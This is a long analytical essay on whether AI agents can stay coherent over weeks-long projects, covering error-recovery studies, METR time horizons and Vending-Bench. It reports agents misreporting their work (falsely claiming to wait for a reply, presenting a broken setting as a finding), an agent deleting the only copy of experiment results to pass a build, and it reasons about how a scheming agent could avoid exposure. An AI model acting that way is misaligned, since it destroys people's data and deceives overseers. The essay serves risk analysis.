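*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) describes the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error without anyone resetting their environment. An irreversible state is "absorbing", because no action leads out of it. The chance of avoiding all such states is the product of the chances of avoiding them each day (or step), so an agent whose risk never falls below some positive minimum must eventually get stuck. Some runs can avoid this indefinitely if the risk shrinks fast enough, and about 87 per cent do if it starts at 1 per cent a day and halves every week.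 An agent might reduce its risk in a similar way by doing its dangerous operations early and then giving up the permissions it used for them.

Resetting the environment at intervals also limits the damage, but resetting the agent's context doesn't, because deleted files stay deleted. Whether an error is fatal often depends on factors outside the agent. Accidentally deleting the museum's database ends the project if there is no backup, but a nightly backup limits the loss to a day's work. Backups don't help once donors' addresses have appeared on a public website.

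### How often real agents recover

The daily rates above are invented, but researchers have measured rates for single steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, most of them a few dozen steps long. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one, and the software and computer-use runs also had a label for every step. After a correct step, the next one was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 per cent in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 per cent.

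Applied to the step rates, the two-state formula suggests that agents are on track about 95 per cent of the time in software engineering and 89 per cent in computer use. But after a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of runs. The figures differ because an agent can take a sensible next step without fixing an earlier mistake. In 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. A recovery rate is useful for predicting long runs only if it measures how often agents repair the damage, which is much harder than counting correct steps.

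Recovery also depended heavily on the environment. On software tasks, agents that had made a mistake still succeeded 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed errors that their own reasoning usually missed. On computer-use tasks, agents noticed their mistakes more often but succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues saw the same general pattern with four harnesses. A single value of r for an agent would hide most of this variation. The museum's project would need several values, because some mistakes there produce an error message and others only a slightly wrong date.

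Some failures don't fit a two-state model. In about 43 per cent of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found a gradual build-up rather than a single decisive mistake. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) fit chains with more states, ending in success or failure, to agents' logs. They caution that the results are meaningful only if the fitted chain passes statistical checks, in particular that the next state depends only on the present one. A false entry in an agent's notes that does harm only after fifty steps would violate this condition, unless the chain had a separate state for runs with a hidden error.

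Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a run with a recovery rate of zero. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's earlier memory would not have reversed the account's name change.

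The same study examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Agents often changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief. Going back to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 runs. In 56 others the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. We can't estimate r from these figures, because the sample contains no runs in which agents recovered and succeeded. A language model also labelled the runs, and the study doesn't report that people checked its labels. Still, the finding suggests that many agents fail to recover even when they have the information they need.

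Irrecoverable errors are harder to count because the usual tests don't check for them. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the tests scored as successes. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of the results of a long-running experiment. It then finished the build and passed the tests. In a three-week project, a later session might have needed those results.

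### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of an error stays constant, using a fully controlled task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50 per cent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69.

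Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, possibly just because the text grew longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, so length had an effect, but accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Very large models handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

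"Thinking" models, which are trained to reason before answering, didn't show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Thinking models also completed far more steps in a single turn. At 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly failed beyond six. These models date from 2025 and their successors are considerably stronger, so the mechanism now matters more than the figures.

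For non-thinking models, removing earlier turns from the context reduced self-conditioning, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve it. This gives some reason to expect that a context reset would help an agent that has been making many errors. The benefit depends on the notes it keeps, however, because a wrong total in them would make every later sum wrong.

Adding numbers is also an unusually strict test. Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrects itself, and they describe success on the task as necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which an agent shops online.

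*Beyond pass@1* (2026) likewise reports that reliability falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors. But if one error ruins a run, correlation alone would have the opposite effect, because at a given average error rate, clustered errors leave more runs with none. An error rate that rises during the run, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, is a better explanation.

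### Consistent and random errors

The models so far treat all errors alike, but for the takeover scenarios it matters whether agents tend to fail in the same direction. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal. His evidence was a survey in which one group ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

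Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced these impressions with measurements. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. If the museum's agent dated a vase to the same wrong century in all 30 attempts, the error would be pure bias. If it named a different century each time, most of the error would be variance. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of the total error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction.

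The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The share of variance was larger when the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer attempts had a clearly higher share of variance.

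Model size had no such uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

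In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, regardless of how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. This objection seems right, and it weakens any inference that a more incoherent model is less able to carry out a plan. One of the researchers conceded in reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and present the effect of length as their most robust finding.

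Even that effect has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can justify many. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same question can't rule this out. The correlation may be enough to predict how errors will look on long tasks, but it is weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

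### What random errors mean for an agent with a wrong goal

Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, whereas sustained strategic coherence concerns what happens within one. Thirty copies of an agent would score as highly incoherent if each consistently pursued a different wrong aim. A schemer that behaved well during testing would produce no errors to analyse. The experiments also needed tasks with a known correct answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives suited these tasks. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Their result therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a hidden goal is probably not the reason when a model fails at a long task for which its training was suitable. It does not show whether a model with a wrong goal could pursue it for weeks.

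Such an agent would also make random errors, and it would recover from many of them as an honest agent would. If it wants control of a budget and sends an invoice to the wrong department, it can send another. But some slips that an honest agent could easily correct would end a secret plan, such as leaving a note about the plan where people will read it. If the chance of such a slip is 1 per cent a day, the plan has a 40 per cent chance of lasting 90 days, as calculated above.

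Running many copies of an agent can reduce random mistakes but raise the risk of exposure. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Copies that check one another's work could likewise remove many random mistakes, but not a wrong goal they all shared. Averaging does not protect against exposure, because one copy's slip can lead people to investigate all of them. A hundred copies, each with a 0.01 per cent daily chance of revealing the plan, would together run about the same risk as one copy with a 1 per cent daily chance.

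## Tests that measure tasks by human working time

The best-known figures on how long a task AI agents can manage are METR's time horizons, which are calculated from the data behind Ord's and Zhao's curves. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its results, explains that a horizon describes how hard a task is, in hours of human work, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours as meaning that an agent can work alone for 12 hours.

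### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. Each task has a success criterion that a program can check, so every attempt either passes or fails.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, it counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher usually estimates the length.

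Next, an agent attempts each task several times, within limits on tokens and time. METR's results page mentions six runs per task, while METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives eight as typical. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, p, to the logarithm of the human time, t:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

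This is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit yields two numbers for each agent. One is h, the 50 per cent horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The other is the slope β, which determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which p is 80 per cent gives

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of just over one hour, which implies a slope of about 0.6. If a later agent had the same slope and a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, its predicted chance of completing a task one working month long (167 hours by METR's count) would be 1 / (1 + (167/40)^0.6), or about 30 per cent. Its 80 per cent horizon would be 40 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about four hours.

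These predictions depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, including the constant half-life curve that Ord first proposed.

| Curve | Predicted success on a 167-hour task | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 30% | 4 hours |
| METR's curve, slope 1 | 19% | 10 hours |
| Constant half-life | 6% | 13 hours |

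An agent with a shallow slope has better odds on very long tasks and worse odds on short ones. The curves diverge further at higher reliability. The agent's 99 per cent horizon would be 24 minutes with a slope of 1 and just over one minute with a slope of 0.6. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

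The formula's only input about the task is how many hours a person would work on it. It has no term for calendar time, number of sessions or interruptions. If two agents both complete a 40-hour task, one in an afternoon and the other over three weeks with a dozen context resets, METR's method scores them the same.

An agent's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks that are as long as its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running such an agent again after a failure would help only with the mixed third. For a project that combines many kinds of work, the kinds the agent always fails probably matter more than the project's length.

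### From one hour to the end of the scale

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month in 2030. METR added that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster rate.

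In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new results, put the growth in time horizons at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizable share of companies' spending on computing.

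Agents soon became too capable for the enlarged collection as well. In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. None of those tasks took people longer than 30 hours. When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends on only a few failures.

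On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version, TH2, with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research, but its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The slowdown expected in the January commentary had not arrived.

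The models did worse on TH2's open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear.

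Most steps an agent might take to build up power can't be checked quickly by running a program. A purchasing agent trying to gain control of the budget can't run a test to find out whether the finance department trusts it, and may wait months for any sign. Rapid growth in the time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weaker evidence about such plans than about tasks like breaking into a computer system, where the agent learns at once whether it has succeeded.

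### How much the figures depend on the analysis

METR's error bars are wide. It estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR post on the limits of the measure, a main author of the 2025 paper writes that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and sees little point in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

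The choice of tasks causes most of this uncertainty. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few public problems in machine-learning research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems. METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine, since the model is generally good at this type of problem.

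Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures raise the 50 per cent horizon because METR's formula can fit them only with a shallower slope. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered record was strictly better. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. Extending both curves to a 167-hour task, which METR didn't do, gives a predicted success rate of about 17 per cent for the real record and 6 per cent for the altered one. Predictions for month-long work therefore depend partly on how often an agent fails tasks that take a few minutes.

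METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Estimates of Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and estimates of its 80 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 2. Most of these methods lowered the 50 per cent horizon and raised the 80 per cent horizon. A version of METR's curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that the differences between the models' fitted slopes are partly noise.

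Human times add further uncertainty because skilled people vary widely in how long they take. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual times lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks METR lists as longest probably include several whose lengths it has overestimated, since overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

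Correcting for failed human attempts changes horizons in the opposite direction. If one person finishes a task in five hours and three others give up after eight, METR records five hours. It ignores the failures because people often gave up for reasons that had little to do with the task. When ErnestScribbler (2026) counted them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. The two corrections would roughly cancel out, but neither is precise enough to rely on. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

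The growth rate is much more certain than the horizons. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every horizon without changing the growth rate. The rate could be wrong, though, if the error grows with task length. For instance, METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data from METR. METR could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks in the earlier collections had no human times.

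In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped this assumption and analysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. An agent's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, whereas going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a factor of ten, is much harder. These tasks can't show whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between 40 and 400 hours.

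If the trend continues, uncertainty about the present level makes little difference to when agents reach a one-month horizon. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 167 hours, or one month of working time, would take just under four doublings. Agents would get there in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the starting point is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the faster forecast shifts by only about four months.

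Longer-range forecasts depend on an assumption about how the trend will change. An AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its horizon, so growth might eventually become faster than exponential. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will be able to fully automate coding somewhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on one number that describes this acceleration. METR's author notes that there is little data on the acceleration.

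### What a long horizon shows about working for weeks

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour work, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows about the earlier repairs. An agent must remember its failed attempts and revise its plan to succeed, so success is evidence of coherence within one attempt at the task.

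By this standard, checking 40,000 catalogue entries at the museum is a short task repeated many times. Working out how the old database linked objects to artists and loan agreements, and rebuilding those links without breaking any, might be a long one. But even when the checking is split among agents, every agent that handles an entry has to follow the registrar's rule about approval. METR's definition classes the checking as short even though it can go wrong if an agent loses that instruction.

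A task that takes a person many hours also needn't take an agent that long. METR says that all of an evaluation's roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, so a single attempt should take a day at most. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in four hours. At 100 tokens a second, an agent with a one-million-token window might compact its context only once in that time, whereas the museum's agent has to resume its work about twenty times.

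A more extreme case is MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. In one short run, an agent completed a rebuild that would take a person weeks. The work was large and intricate, but the goal stayed fixed throughout. The original program's behaviour also determines the correct output for any input, which is far better feedback than most projects offer. Rahman and colleagues found that agents recover from a mistake much more often when something in the environment exposes the mistake.

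Interruptions have little effect on METR's results, because METR restarts a run when its equipment breaks down. This is the right way to measure how hard a task an agent can do, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent can recover from a breakdown, which would be part of its job in daily use.

An agent can also keep to its goal more easily in METR's tasks than in most jobs. METR writes the tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that someone with no background knowledge can start immediately. It compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need less time. No one changes the instructions or waits for a reply while the agent works, whereas the museum changes its mind about the loan records in the second week.

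METR's author calls it "fraught" to speculate about the effects of horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can do a person's job for three years entirely alone, or that it can do so only with as much feedback from a manager as a person would get. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction when the author wrote this, so there was no right answer about which meaning applied.

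Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require reading a screen and using a mouse, partly because the models had poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. An agent on a project that mixes such activities may fail at an easy step long before it has trouble remembering its plan.

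A one-month horizon would be strong evidence about whether an agent could carry out the kind of fast takeover Cotra describes, which requires many dependent steps in a short time. It would be fairly weak evidence about whether a lone agent could win people's trust over several months, because METR's tasks mostly don't test the abilities needed for that.

### Comparisons with real work

In autumn 2026, AI companies began to publish data on how agents perform in the companies' own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

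OpenAI followed this in November with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the report's main figures. Without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take between two and four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed three-quarters of the complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

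The two reports are compatible, because an intern who sometimes completes a three-day task may still fail half of the three-hour ones. A researcher directing the work can also discard a bad attempt, start again with better instructions and keep track of the overall aim, so much of the coherence over weeks comes from the researcher. The success rate without help is the better guide to what an agent could do by itself.

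In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with these data and with similar figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. METR had not measured all the models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the estimated 80 per cent horizon was 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshot both companies' figures by a factor of more than 100.

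Naam's method gives an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures must be about 12 minutes and nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and concludes that the charts mislead people about the present and the future.

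If the twelve-minute figure and the success rate of nearly half on three-hour tasks describe the same kind of work, METR's formula fits both with a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and a slope of about 0.6, the same slope as for Opus 4.6. Agents inside OpenAI seem to fail short tasks fairly often and complete long ones fairly often, as agents do in METR's tests, but with a much lower overall success rate.

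Naam answers several objections in an addendum, including that some tasks at a company may be impossible. Such tasks could greatly shorten an agent's 80 per cent horizon. If 10 per cent of tasks are impossible for anyone, an agent has to succeed at 89 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. With a slope of 0.6, that makes its 80 per cent horizon about a third as long. If 15 per cent are impossible, the horizon is a tenth as long, and if more than 20 per cent are, no 80 per cent horizon exists. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for a large part of a 33-fold gap, although METR's collection may contain a few faulty tasks as well.

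Another objection is that the ECI may not be a good basis for estimating horizons. With a slope of 0.6, the figure of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50 per cent horizon of about 270 hours, nine times as long as the longest task in the collection METR used until November. This side of Naam's comparison therefore relies on an extrapolation that METR had warned would be unreliable. Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and complains that Anthropic hasn't released data detailed enough to check.

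The human hours may not be comparable either. A researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code, so a job that takes this person one hour might take METR's contractors several. The same work would then count as a longer task on METR's scale, and part of the gap would come from this difference in whose time is measured. The rest is probably because real work is messier than test tasks. METR found in its first paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in a later study that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole of the work instead of running automatic tests. Naam is right, as METR had already said, that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of job one can hand to an agent.

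Epoch AI tested agents on its own employees' work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the same standards as staff work. The agents had to find the background information themselves. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised every submission. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for employees.

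The test gets harder over time because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task and now partly automates it. Models could therefore improve considerably while the score stays at 65 per cent.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement, in line with METR's November results. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced colleague would probably have spotted the faulty setting within minutes, but an agent working alone for three weeks might have planned its next experiments around the false result.

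## Simulated businesses that run for a year

A simulated business lets researchers watch what an agent does in the months after it makes a mistake. The software simulates a calendar, a bank account and a population of customers, and a simulated year passes in hours or days of real time. Money the agent wastes in March is still missing in April, and nobody steps in to correct the mistake.

### The first vending machine

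*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated and real businesses, chose easy work so that failures would reflect poor coherence over time rather than hard problems. The agent found wholesalers through a search engine, ordered goods by email, told a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collected the cash. It started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies and estimated how sales of each product would respond to its price.

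A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of external memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who played for five hours without preparation, reached $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that derailed.

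Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, shows how this happened. The agent assumed that the goods it ordered had arrived before they had. In most of the failed runs, this mistake came from an email giving an expected delivery date. The agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods might not arrive until the afternoon, and the second agent reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again later.

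Sonnet had also misread a rule. The simulation ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row, but Sonnet took this to mean ten days without sales. It searched for an emergency contact, emailed an executive team that didn't exist and then announced that the business had closed. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. Sonnet treated the fee as theft and reported it to the FBI. When the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only law enforcement could deal with it. By its own count, it had lost $24 and had $476 at risk. The exchange went on for nearly 700 more messages, and Sonnet never went back to selling.

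Sonnet's understanding of its situation went wrong first, then its plan, and finally its goal. Each step was fairly reasonable given the false belief before it, since a closed business shouldn't be paying fees. Nothing irreversible had happened, but the chance of recovery had fallen to almost nothing. The two-state model above instead treats that chance as a fixed daily rate.

Other models began with the same mistake, with different results. In its worst run, o3-mini started describing its actions in words instead of calling the tools, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and demanded $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order that had arrived. Models rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after declaring its business a failure early on. About 800 messages later, it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock,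 and it began selling again.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether a full context window caused these breakdowns. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the window filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled. They concluded that memory limits probably weren't the cause.

These averages are weak evidence. Leaving out one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises the correlation to about 0.8, but that doesn't establish a link either, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day will tend to both fill its context window and stop selling late. An agent also starts losing information only once its window is full, so any harm from forgetting would come after that, and seven of the nine models did stop selling after that point. The logs are stronger evidence, because the trouble usually began with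 a delivery email only a few days old. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse than agents with smaller ones.

### A harder year

In 2025, Andon Labs replaced the test with a second version that adds some of the disorder the company had encountered with real vending machines. According to the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent again starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The run now lasts a simulated year, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end, as the agent's instructions state, and unsold stock doesn't count.

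Suppliers are now less reliable. Some quote absurd prices or offer one product and deliver another, and even the honest ones expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders to help it cope. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens on average. According to a third-party summary, *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* (2026), the context window holds 69,000 tokens and the harness trims it automatically. If so, a run would overflow the window hundreds of times, and the agent would depend on its notes for anything that happened months ago.

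Gemini 3 Pro led in late 2025 with $5,478. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515. That month, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models, with each model's results averaged over six runs. The most recent figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item of 15 November about a post by Andon Labs. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth.

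| Model | Average final balance | Spread on the September leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but the gap is smaller than the spread of Opus 5's results, so it could be partly chance. In a 2026 talk that AI Engineer published, Petersson said that Opus 4.8 and Fable had earlier scored below the older Opus 4.7, and that the team at first suspected a fault in the benchmark.

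Andon Labs estimates, by calculation rather than from human play, that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* also cites. The calculation uses the most profitable product that models found in early runs, assumes that a good negotiator could buy it at half the supplier's price, and allows 60 days of sales data for working out how best to fill the machine. After that, the machine would earn about $206 a day. The best models now make roughly a quarter of the total. Much of the remaining gap depends on the half-price assumption, so it reflects bargaining as much as coherence.

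### What the balance measures

Suppose one agent buys cans of cola for $1.00 each, another buys them for $1.40, and both sell them for $2.00. The first makes a profit of $1.00 per can and the second makes 60 cents. If they sell the same number of cans each day, the first agent earns as much in 219 days as the second does in a year.

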